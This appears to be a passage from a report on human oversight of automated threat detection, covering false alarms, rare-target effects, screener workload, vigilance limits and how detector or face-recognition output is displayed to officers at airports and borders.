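Suppose, for illustration, that a detector examines one million bags, 10 of which contain a real threat. It catches 90% of the threats and flags 5% of the harmless bags, so it raises 9 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 5,600 is real, and a screener who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.98% of the time.

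The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a bag that contains a threat as one that doesn't. An alarm therefore raises the odds of a threat, but only from about 1 in 100,000 to about 18 in 100,000.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 0.5% | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold relieves the staff, since a screener who handles 1,000 bags a shift would see 5 false alarms instead of 50. But a real alarm would still come only about once in 111 shifts.

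Frequent false alarms lower compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Frequent misses lower reliance, because an operator who knows that the detector misses things will search unmarked bags more carefully. A bag search exposes a false alarm within minutes, but checkpoint staff may never hear about a miss. Screeners therefore learn to doubt alarms much faster than they learn to doubt that unmarked bags are safe.

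### Three detectors and 122 screeners

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, while software drew red frames around possible explosive material.

Bare explosives are the hardest of these targets because they lack the battery, wires and detonator that make a bomb recognizable. The machines have trouble with them too. Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* that current dual-energy X-ray machines sort materials broadly into organic, inorganic and metallic. Dynamite can therefore look like a bar of marzipan.

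The experiment compared three detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre where Hügli worked, gives the compliance figures:

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Standard, switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

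The standard detector and the one with fewer alarms distinguish explosives from harmless items equally well (d′ of about 1.9) and differ only in their criterion, the threshold for raising an alarm. The part-time detector simulates a policy of using the software only on some bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

Switching the standard detector off for most bags removed three-quarters of its false alarms but hardly changed how often screeners complied. Screeners complied much more often with the detector that had fewer alarms than with this part-time one, although both flagged 5% of harmless bags. They seem to have responded to the share of alarms that were real, and much less to how often alarms occurred.

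If 30% of alarms are real, a perfect screener would comply with exactly those 30%, so complying with about 30% of alarms is not in itself a mistake. The screeners complied more often with true alarms than with false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. But with the standard detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and caught fewer of these explosives than the software would have caught alone.

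They did far better with complete bombs, finding between 79% and 88% of them. This was true even with the part-time detector, which marked only 21% of these bombs.

A likely reason for the difference is what the screener sees inside the frame. A bomb has visible wires and a battery, but a bare explosive is a lump that looks like cheese, as did the contents of many earlier false alarms. Looking harder at the same picture adds little, whereas a swab for traces of explosive provides new evidence.

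People may also learn which types of alarm to doubt. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that participants in a simulated ship-navigation task followed an aid's advice less on harder collision problems, apparently because the aid was less reliable there. This is reasonable, but it means people reject help on the problems where they are likely to need it most.

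Correct alarms were far more common in this experiment than they are at work. According to CASRA, projected images of fake threats and covert tests together raise the share of bags with a simulated explosive to about 1–2%. At that rate, only 4–8% of the standard detector's alarms would be correct, even counting the tests. Screeners could therefore comply less often at a real checkpoint. But screeners at work may have to answer for missing a test item, and nobody in the experiment did.

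### A better detector, and knives outside the frame

David Hügli (also spelled Huegli) later led an experiment with a more accurate detector, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). The analysis covered 99 screeners. The detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct.

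The screeners could tell most of the correct alarms from the incorrect ones. They found 90% to 93% of the bombs, compared with 75% for the software. This is encouraging, but the test included no bare explosives, which had produced the strong cry-wolf effect in 2020.

Some of the false alarms were "miscues", in which the software framed a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. A screener who dismissed such a frame was right that it contained no explosive. But the groups that received miscues missed roughly 8 percentage points more of the knives than the group that did not. One possible explanation is that screeners stopped searching once they had dismissed the frame, treating a cleared alarm as a cleared bag.

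### Rarity raises the demand for evidence

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, even when no machine has raised false alarms. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only 10% were. Papesh adds in *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* (Scientific American) that the effect persisted when participants had to judge how certain they were, and when they got a second chance to view some of the pairs.

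This is the low-prevalence effect, which psychologists first studied in visual search. A conference abstract by Patrick Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual pattern. When targets are rare, hits and false alarms both fall, and people give up sooner on images without a target. The fall in both suggests that people need stronger evidence before they report a target, since a loss of sensitivity alone would not reduce false alarms.

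A stricter criterion is what signal detection theory recommends to anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. The ideal observer answers "threat" only if the evidence is at least

[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless case, where p is the base rate. If half of all cases are threats and both errors are equally costly, the required ratio is 1. At a base rate of 10% it is 9. With 10 threats in a million bags it is about 100,000, and few X-ray images are that incriminating.

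But the two errors are not equally bad. If missing a bomb is 100,000 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, the ratio returns to about 1, and the screener should be as ready to say "threat" as if half of the bags were dangerous. An agency can make that calculation, but a screener will find it difficult to act on all day. Every needless search lengthens the queue and annoys a passenger, while the screener almost never experiences the consequences of a miss.

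Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have found the effect in professional groups as well as novices. It is less clear how strong it remains when people have an AI aid. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 people blocks of 40 face pairs with an AI's answer beside each pair. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block. Participants leaned strongly towards "match" in the 10% and 5% blocks, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between blocks.

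That result is weaker than it sounds, because a 10% block contained only four mismatches and a 5% block only two, so a single difficult pair could change the average considerably. The estimated effect in the 10% block was an increase in missed mismatches, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, and Kokje and colleagues did not. Lyu, Levari and colleagues also found that the effect of rarity depends on feedback (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). This is a problem for training, because feedback that might improve an officer's skill could also teach the officer to expect no impostors, as it may have done with Fysh and Bindemann's students.

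### How trust forms, and what it predicts

Trust in a machine comes largely from experience with it. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) adds a third facet, a person's willingness to rely on the system, to the earlier distinction between attitude and behaviour.

Screeners see a detector's false alarms, but they see nothing when it correctly clears a bag. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% shows nothing for 95 of every 100 harmless bags and puts a red frame on the other five. When real threats are very rare, nearly every frame the screener sees is therefore a mistake. A frame around something easily recognized as harmless, such as a jar of honey, probably reduces trust more than a frame around an object that the screener could not identify either.

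Chavaillaz and colleagues tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, one of whom they later excluded. The participants looked for guns and knives in grey X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time, and they could switch freely between no help, a general warning and a frame around the suspected object. The aid never missed a weapon, but it raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object.

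| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| d′ without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d′ with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance | 96% | 88% |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The aid helped the students but made no measurable difference to the screeners. The screeners still complied with it and relied on it more than the students did, although their trust ratings were not significantly higher. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners were better at estimating how reliable the aid was and used it as a back-up to confirm their own decisions.

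A simpler explanation for the reliance figures is that participants would have cleared most of the bags anyway. Reliance was the share of bags a person cleared when the aid reported no weapon, and none of those bags contained one. Participants' average d′ and criterion imply that, without the aid, screeners cleared about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%. They could have scored almost the same "reliance" while ignoring the aid completely. An agency that calculated reliance this way from its checkpoint records could mistake skilled screeners for ones who defer to the aid.

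Students who gave higher trust ratings also complied more, with a correlation of 0.56. Among the 12 screeners who regularly used the aid's help, the correlation was −0.06, but that sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

The 2025 experiment used the same questionnaire with a larger group. Average trust was about 3 out of 7 whether the software's errors were ordinary false alarms, miscues or a mixture. Yet screeners whose software made only miscues complied with fewer of its wrong alarms than the other screeners did. Huegli and colleagues suspect that trust depended mainly on how well the software detected bombs, which was the same for everyone. This could also explain why trust was lower than in the 2019 study, where the aid never missed a weapon.

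Ratings and behaviour are likely to differ because the questionnaire covers the system in general, with statements such as "The system is reliable", while a screener decides about one alarm at a time with the picture in view. The rules and the queue also affect that decision, as in the earlier example of a screener's shift.

Other research does find a link between people's trust in automation and how they work with it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites work in which people with higher trust monitored a system less effectively. Kokje and colleagues report that in Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's study of face-matching teams, people more inclined to trust automation in general gained more from the AI's help. Trust ratings may therefore identify people who tend to rely on machines, but they are a poor guide to whether a given screener will dismiss the next alarm.

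### Is it algorithm aversion?

Some people may reject a machine's advice simply because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The term often refers to people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still makes fewer mistakes than they do. In their review, Kokje and colleagues mention people who consider themselves experts and overrate their own ability. They also describe the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer a machine's advice to a human's, for example on tasks they find difficult.

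The screeners in the 2020 experiment seem to have learned from experience how much to trust the alarms. Their compliance rose to 48% when half of the alarms were real. Aversion to advice from software explains this less well, because it would have led them to resist all three detectors to a similar degree. Screeners could learn to respond differently to a detector whose alarms are more often real.

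Dismissals in face matching are harder to explain as a reaction to the system's errors. In two of their experiments, Mueller and colleagues told 110 Londoners that their face-recognition system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system then made no errors, so participants who scored below it can't have been reacting to its mistakes. A more likely cause is confidence in their own judgment, especially since these participants had only weak insight into how well they were doing.

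A poor reputation doesn't seem to have much effect either. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that an AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The system was the same each time and was right in about 93% of cases. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions.

These causes call for different remedies. A screener who has learned to expect false alarms might trust a detector more if it produced fewer of them. Fewer false alarms would do little to sway an officer who is sure whether two faces match and has never learned how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

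### Where to set the threshold

Frequent false alarms lead screeners to ignore true ones. If the detector's threshold is raised so that it marks only the most suspicious bags, each alarm is more likely to be correct and screeners probably pay more attention to it, but more threats pass unmarked. Screeners find most complete bombs without help. They are most likely to overlook an unmarked bare explosive, and nobody will know they missed it.

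The 2020 experiment gives some idea of the amounts involved. The table below counts only searches prompted by an alarm and assumes that each detector catches bare explosives at its overall hit rate.

| Detector | What happens after an alarm | Bare explosives searched, per 100 | Harmless bags searched, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Screener decides on screen | about 43 | fewer than 10 |
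| Standard | Staff search every marked bag | 86 | 20 |
| Fewer alarms | Staff search every marked bag | 60 | 5 |
| Computed tomography, expected performance | Staff search every marked bag | 80 or more | 5 or fewer |

If staff search every marked bag, the standard detector finds more bare explosives than the one with fewer alarms. But when screeners judge the alarms on screen, they dismiss so many of the standard detector's correct ones that the fewer-alarms detector does better if every bag it marks is searched. Raising the threshold to reduce alarms is not enough by itself. Even with the fewer-alarms detector, screeners who decided on screen caught fewer bare explosives than the detector would have alone.

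Hügli and colleagues therefore recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of a detector's alarms are real. CASRA specifies that screeners should send every marked bag to secondary search. Threats are so rare at actual airports that real alarms are practically always in the minority, so the advice amounts to a general rule. The 2025 experiment led to the same recommendation. Under both recommendations, screeners would still inspect the image for guns, knives and bombs that the software had missed.

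Under this rule, the screener can no longer reject an alarm, which is part of supervision in the strict sense. A colleague who can open the bag or swab it decides instead. This seems worthwhile for bare explosives, because the colleague has evidence that the first screener lacked. But the colleague, too, will check thousands of harmless bags for each real threat and could start to swab carelessly, a possibility the experiments did not test.

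The main argument against searching every flagged bag is the time it takes. If a search takes three minutes (an invented figure), the detector in the opening example requires about 280 hours of searching for each real threat it finds. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would require about 28 hours. CASRA says that searching a fifth of all bags, as the standard detector would require, is impractical. It cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could resolve alarms on 5% of bags by trace detection without slowing down.

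This is why some countries let screeners clear alarms on screen. In the 2020 experiment, screeners cleared most of the standard detector's false alarms, and their final false alarm rate was about the same as with the other two detectors. Most countries, however, send marked bags straight to secondary search.

Another argument for a higher threshold is deterrence. CASRA suggests that a 60% hit rate might be enough to deter terrorists, who have often chosen methods with a low risk of being caught. This is speculative, because it assumes that attackers roughly know the odds, and an attacker who expects to die may weigh the risk of arrest differently.

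Better scanners only partly resolve the dispute. Newer machines based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, were expected to bring false alarm rates below 5%, making it practical to search every marked bag. But even at 5%, nearly every alarm is false, as the opening example showed, so screeners with the power to dismiss alarms would still have good reason to do so habitually.

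Agencies have made only part of this trade-off public. European rules set reliability standards for explosives detectors, and Huegli and colleagues report that multi-view machines meeting the C2 standard typically have hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%. The TSA does not publish the rates it requires. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (2018) describes an analysis the TSA commissioned of attackers who come through the passenger checkpoint, to help it improve safety and the use of its resources. Without figures for both kinds of error, an outsider can't tell whether a checkpoint with few alarms has an accurate detector or one with a high threshold.

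## How do workload, time pressure and long watches affect supervision?

An instruction to search every marked bag works only if enough people are free to carry it out. Operators can have too many outputs to check, too little time for each one, or a watch so uneventful that their attention drifts. A screener may face all three problems in one shift, and each needs a different remedy. For example, more staff will shorten a queue but won't help a screener stay alert after years without seeing a real threat.

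### When alarms arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a checkpoint lane handles 180 bags an hour, the software flags 20% of them, and an operator takes 40 seconds to check each alarm. (All three figures are invented.) The lane then produces 36 alarms an hour, which take 24 minutes to check, so the operator is busy 40% of the time. Planners call this share occupancy:

occupancy = alarms per hour × seconds per alarm / 3,600

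A manager who sees an operator idle for more than half of each hour may well assign that person a second lane, and then a third.

| Lanes | Alarms per hour | Checking time per hour | Occupancy | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 24 minutes | 40% | 13 seconds |
| 2 | 72 | 48 minutes | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 3 | 108 | 72 minutes | 120% | keeps growing |

The last column assumes that alarms arrive at random and that every check takes exactly 40 seconds. The average wait is 40 × u / [2 × (1 − u)] seconds, where u is the occupancy. Adding the second lane doubles the work but makes the wait six times as long, because alarms sometimes come in clusters and a busy operator has little spare time to catch up.

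With three lanes, 108 alarms arrive each hour and the operator can check 90. After two hours, 36 alarms are waiting, and a new one would wait 24 minutes. In practice, somebody would complain long before that, and the operator would start checking faster. To get back to 80% occupancy, the operator would have to check each alarm in 27 seconds, a third less than before. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) cites field research in which screeners did speed up when passenger queues were long.

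A detector with fewer false alarms would also help. If it flagged only 5% of bags, the three lanes together would keep the operator busy 30% of the time.

Checked baggage already works roughly like this. At one US airport described by Airport Improvement (2026), nearly 95% of checked bags pass through the scanner without further screening. TSA officers in a separate room see images only of the bags that set off an alarm. They clear most of these on screen, and staff handle less than 1% of all bags. If each alarm took 40 seconds to review, an officer who was busy 80% of the time could cover about 1,440 bags an hour.

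The TSA also wants to make on-screen alarm review regional, according to its *Checked Baggage Roadmap*. Officers in one room could then review alarms from several airports in a single queue, so none would sit idle while alarms piled up at another airport. But the benefit shrinks when every airport is busy at once, as on the evening before a holiday.

### Vehicle scans at the border

CBP now has many more images to review. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) describes drive-through X-ray portals that CBP has been installing in front of inspection booths since 2020. A vehicle passes through the portal, an officer in a command centre checks the image for anything unusual, and the result goes to the officer in the booth. Before the portals, CBP generally scanned only vehicles that an officer had picked out for a closer look. GAO told Congress in January 2026 that the portals scan every approaching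 vehicle unless the driver chooses an opt-out lane.

The share of passenger vehicles scanned rose from 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2024, and the share of commercial vehicles from 16% to 27%, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). Congress has told CBP to plan for scanning all passenger and commercial vehicles by 2027. During trials of the scanning portals, CBP officials found they needed more officers to run the equipment and review the images.

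A 2024 bill would have created a pilot programme of civilian image technicians for this work. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Border Enforcement, Security, and Trade (BEST) Facilitation Act of 2024* (2024) includes an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office that CBP would need 200 technicians and 40 supervisors and support staff. If each technician spent 1,800 hours a year looking at images, with no time for training or anything else, the 200 would have this long for each one:

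| Images per year | Basis | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | Scans by large systems in fiscal 2023 | 141 seconds |
| 51 million | 40% of passenger and 90% of commercial vehicles | 25 seconds |
| 115 million | Every car, truck and rail container entering by land | 11 seconds |

The middle row takes the rates that CBP expects at crossings with the new systems and applies them to all traffic in fiscal 2024, so it is too high for the near future. The budget office also allowed for officers reviewing some of the images themselves. But the table shows that a reasonable staffing plan can quickly leave only a few seconds per truck if scanning grows and staffing does not. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported that Senator Maggie Hassan had asked CBP whether staffing problems could prevent it from meeting the scanning mandate.

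CBP is also investing in software to detect anomalies in the images. The software may highlight where officers should look, but it will not reduce the number of images they review if they still have to look at every one. Letting it clear some vehicles without human review would reduce that number, but those vehicles would no longer get a second check.

### Bursts of alerts at towers and in cyber defence

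Average occupancy is a poor measure of workload when alerts come in bursts. Suppose an agent handles alerts from ten border surveillance towers, each producing three an hour, and needs a minute to check the picture for each alert. On average, the agent is busy half the time. But if a group of people splits up near several towers and sets off 15 alerts in ten minutes, the agent has 15 minutes of checking to do in ten, just when the alerts are most likely to be real. Smugglers could cause such a burst on purpose by first sending a few people across somewhere else.

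Analysts in a security operations centre, the office that monitors an organisation's networks for intrusions, have a similar problem, but no physical limit restricts the number of alerts as a road restricts the number of trucks. One badly written detection rule can produce thousands of alerts overnight. An analyst who needs ten minutes to investigate an alert can handle at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the software raises 100, the analyst has to leave more than half unexamined or spend less than five minutes on each.

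The backlog of alerts is also easier to ignore than a line of passengers. An unread alert looks the same in the log all day, even though an intruder may be copying files in the meantime. As at the border, an attacker can deliberately set off alerts to keep the analysts busy.

For both jobs, an agency should plan for the busiest 15 minutes as well as the average, and decide in advance which alerts can wait. Otherwise the person on duty has to invent a rule for skipping alerts while already falling behind.

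### Two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested how having less time to look affects face matching. They recruited 129 US residents online and showed each one 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds, with a third of the pairs shown for each length of time. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether they matched and rated that answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer, without seeing the faces again.

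The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers stated this in the instructions. They created its six errors by reversing answers on pairs close to the cut-off, as Carragher and Hancock had done.

Average accuracy rose from 65.3% before participants saw the system's answer to 78.9% afterwards. The researchers' averages also imply the following figures for each viewing time:

| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain |
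|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

The aid helped most at two seconds, and the difference from the ten-second condition was statistically significant. An earlier experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effect was not significant, probably because participants were already doing well without help.

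Participants also changed their answers more often when they had less time, in 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. This may be due to more mistakes rather than greater deference to the machine. Their first answers were wrong more often at two seconds, which gave them more occasions to disagree with the system. The rate of changed answers divided by the rate of wrong first answers was almost the same, at 0.48 for two seconds and 0.46 for ten.

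For supervision, it matters more whether haste makes people accept more of the machine's errors. On pairs that the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% of its original value with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten. This is roughly what one would expect if haste made oversight worse, but the differences between viewing times were not statistically significant.

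The experiment was unlikely to settle the matter because each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the only possible scores were 0, 50 and 100%. Everyone also saw the same six errors, so one odd pair could have had a large effect. Measuring how well people supervise software under pressure gets harder as the software becomes more accurate. To show each person ten errors per viewing time at the same system accuracy, the researchers would have needed 130 pairs for each viewing time, or 390 in all. For a system that is right 99.9% of the time, they would have needed 10,000 pairs per viewing time.

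The results on confidence are more informative about why errors get through. When participants had called their own answer a guess, they switched to the system's answer 30% of the time when the system was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. When they had called their answer definite, they switched about 7% of the time in both cases. They used the system most where they felt least sure, which is sensible, but their uncertainty did not help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

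Unlike these participants, an officer at a passport desk can look at the traveller again after a surprising result. But a ten-second limit creates little time pressure, since Hua and colleagues note that people with no limit usually take five or six seconds per pair. In practice, pressure more often comes from a limit on total time, such as a target of 40 to 70 seconds for everything an officer has to do with a passenger. Earlier research suggests that an overall limit can do more harm than a limit on each case.

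Final accuracy understates how much time pressure weakened the human check. When participants had two seconds instead of ten, the accuracy of their own first answers fell by nearly five points, but the table shows a drop of only two points in final accuracy because the software made up for most of the loss. A manager who looks only at final accuracy might decide that moving a queue five times as fast is worth the two points, without noticing that the agency would be paying for a weaker human check.

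### Watching for something that rarely happens

On quiet shifts, people tend to detect less the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of these double jumps as time went on, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to half an hour.

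There are several explanations for why detection declines during a long watch. One is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, which would explain why detection usually falls faster when events come more quickly. Another is that monotony lets the mind wander. A third, which fits baggage screening better, is that people gradually save effort by searching for less time and becoming less willing to say "threat". In signal detection terms, this changes the criterion but need not reduce sensitivity.

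Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, doubted that Mackworth's clock was a good model for airport screening. In the laboratory studies they reviewed, signals lasted at most a second and a half, so a brief lapse meant a miss. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener decides, and the screener can stop or reverse the belt. Screeners also have interruptions, such as asking a colleague for advice or waiting for passengers to collect their bags.

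Some jobs created by automation require unbroken attention, unlike approving cases one by one, because the chance to intervene passes quickly. A screener may have only a few seconds to stop software from diverting a bag. The same is true of an officer who listens for mistakes as software translates an interview, or an agent who watches live video from a border camera for something the software has missed.

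Experience may not help much with monitoring live video. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* tested whether people noticed an unexpected event in security footage while attending to something else. Some people with experience monitoring such footage still missed it. Longer clips did not make the problem worse, contrary to the researchers' expectations, although the added footage was so dull that viewers may have relaxed during it and paid attention again when something happened.

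### Should screeners stop after 20 minutes?

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally review cabin baggage images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The same rule applies to hold baggage when the images come without interruption. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), an amendment of May 2025, changed how authorities certify screeners but did not change the limit. In 2015, TSA officers worked at the X-ray for up to 30 minutes at a time. Speed and colleagues, who were designing a study for the TSA, could not establish where that number came from.

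The European limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening either, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They tested the limit over four months at an international airport. In a quiet room near the checkpoint, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. The researchers measured detection with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into images of real bags.

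The two groups detected almost the same share of these fake threats, 85.5% in the long sessions and 85.7% in the short ones. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time when images arrived quickly but stayed stable when they arrived at a slow or average rate. Screeners also became quicker and sent fewer bags for a search as the session went on. This is the effort-saving pattern, but the researchers had no false alarm rates, so they could not rule out a loss of sensitivity.

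Screeners in the long sessions could stop when they felt tired, so the sessions were shorter than the design suggests, averaging 35 minutes. Most said that about half an hour was ideal and that it became hard to go on after 30 to 40 minutes. Buser and colleagues think limits of 30 or 40 minutes deserve consideration, and their data support this for quiet rooms where people can stop when they need to. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), screeners who worked for 60 minutes without a break reported more distress than those who took breaks, which gives some reason for caution about fixed hour-long sessions.

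At busy checkpoints, however, detection can decline within half an hour. Buser and colleagues cite a study of airport screeners who viewed more than 5.4 images a minute. The screeners' hit rate fell from 94% at first to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share of threats they missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, mostly in the last ten minutes. The 20-minute rule looks about right for a fast lane.

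Latscha and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1,482 screeners at a European airport, who worked both beside the lanes and in a remote room. They analysed 642,035 decisions on projected threats. The hit rate fell slightly over sessions of about 20 minutes in both places, and more steeply when the workload was high. Screeners missed 13.1% of the threats when working beside the lanes and about one percentage point fewer in the remote room. The remote room was quieter (32 decibels against 65) and had no impatient passengers, but the study could not show which of these differences mattered.

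In both field studies, differences between individual screeners were much larger than the effects of time and workload, so an agency would probably gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from adjusting session length. Hit rates on projected pictures may also be weak evidence of how well screeners would detect a determined smuggler. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

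Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' own study is the best evidence against strict limits in general. It followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women and chose their own breaks. The experts' ability to find cancer did not change over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Since the number of cancers they found hardly changed, nearly all the recalls they avoided were false alarms.

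This result does not transfer directly to airports. A mammogram reader who starts the day by recalling too many healthy women has room to become less suspicious, but a screener who becomes less suspicious may let a bomb through. Rare threats and frequent false alarms already make screeners less suspicious. A break can partly reverse the change. The mammogram readers recalled more women again after resting, which was a drawback in their work, though the same effect might help at a checkpoint.

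Together, these studies support session limits that depend on how quickly images arrive. A screener in a quiet remote room could reasonably continue for half an hour or more, with the freedom to stop earlier, while a screener on a crowded lane should switch positions after 20 minutes. None of the studies tested people who see only alarms all day, so it is unclear whether the same limits suit a checked-baggage room.

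### Does AI reduce the work or change it?

Military planners have hoped that AI would reduce soldiers' mental workload, but *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) listed the relation between trust and workload among the subjects that still needed research. In baggage screening, a rough calculation shows how AI could either reduce or increase workload.

Screeners in Buser and colleagues' long-session group took an average of 3.6 seconds per image, or six minutes for 100 bags. Suppose software clears the bags it doesn't flag and leaves screeners only the alarms, which take 40 seconds each because they are the difficult cases. If it flags 5% of bags, screeners spend 3 minutes 20 seconds on the alarms, a saving of only 44% even though the software handles 95% of the bags. If it flags 20%, they spend more than 13 minutes. The software saves time only if it flags fewer than 9% of bags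 (3.6 divided by 40). Where screeners must still check every image for guns and knives, the time spent on alarms is added to the original six minutes.

Experiments also show that automated aids can help people under time pressure. Hua and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study in which time pressure made people less accurate when they worked alone, but not when they had an automated aid. They also cite a medical experiment in which people in a hurry searched less of each X-ray image if they had such an aid. These results are compatible, because an aid can keep accuracy up while people search less, but the reduced searching becomes a problem when the aid misses something.

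The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable at it, and then ask those same people to monitor the machine. Operators must then watch for long periods, which people do badly. They also lose the daily practice that maintains their skills, and they lose more of it as the machine becomes more reliable. They still need those skills when the machine fails, probably in a case that is harder than usual.

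An officer in a checked-baggage room who sees only the bags that the software flags gets plenty of practice with suspicious images but almost none with ordinary ones. After a few years, the officer might find it harder to notice that an unflagged bag looks wrong, or to screen every bag when the software is down. This prediction follows from Bainbridge's argument, but the studies of screeners described here did not test it.

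Equipment failures, at least, are common enough to plan for. In fiscal 2024, CBP aimed to have its large vehicle scanners available 95% of the time. GAO found that average availability was 90% and that only about half of the individual systems met the target. When a portal is out of service, the officer in the booth has to use the interview, the documents and the car's appearance to decide whether to send it for a search. Officers used to waiting for the command centre's answer would need regular practice at deciding without it, which would take up some of the hours the scanner was supposed to save.

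## How should the machine's output be shown?

The same face-recognition software can show a border officer the word "match", a number between 0 and 1, or two photographs, with its answer hidden until the officer has given theirs. An agency can change the display without buying a better system or hiring anyone, so it is one of the cheaper things to get right. There are good experiments on whether to show a verdict or a score, and on whether to mark a suspicious spot. Researchers know much less about whether the person or the machine should answer first, or how much work it should take to reject the machine's answer.

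### A verdict or a score

An officer who sees only the verdict can't tell whether a pair barely passed the software's cut-off or passed easily. Mueller and colleagues tested the effect of showing people this difference.

The 160 pairs of faces reflected the ethnic mix of London, and 16 (10%) showed two different people. One group of 54 Londoners saw the system's score, from 0 to 1 with the cut-off at 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Everyone rated each pair twice on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first alone and then with the system's output.

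The output improved sensitivity (d′) by almost the same amount in both groups, though nobody reached the system's 100% accuracy. The groups differed in their criterion. People who saw only verdicts were more willing to answer "match", so they missed more mismatches. This bias developed within the first 40 pairs and affected even their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the system's output for that pair. After a run of "match" verdicts, people apparently expected another. The group that saw scores shifted the same way, but later and less.

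The verdicts probably did not cause all of the bias towards "match". Another 111 people judged the same faces without any system, and they leaned towards "match" significantly more than the group with scores did, but did not differ clearly from the group with verdicts. The rarity of mismatches may produce most of the bias by itself. If so, the score reduced the bias more than the verdict increased it.

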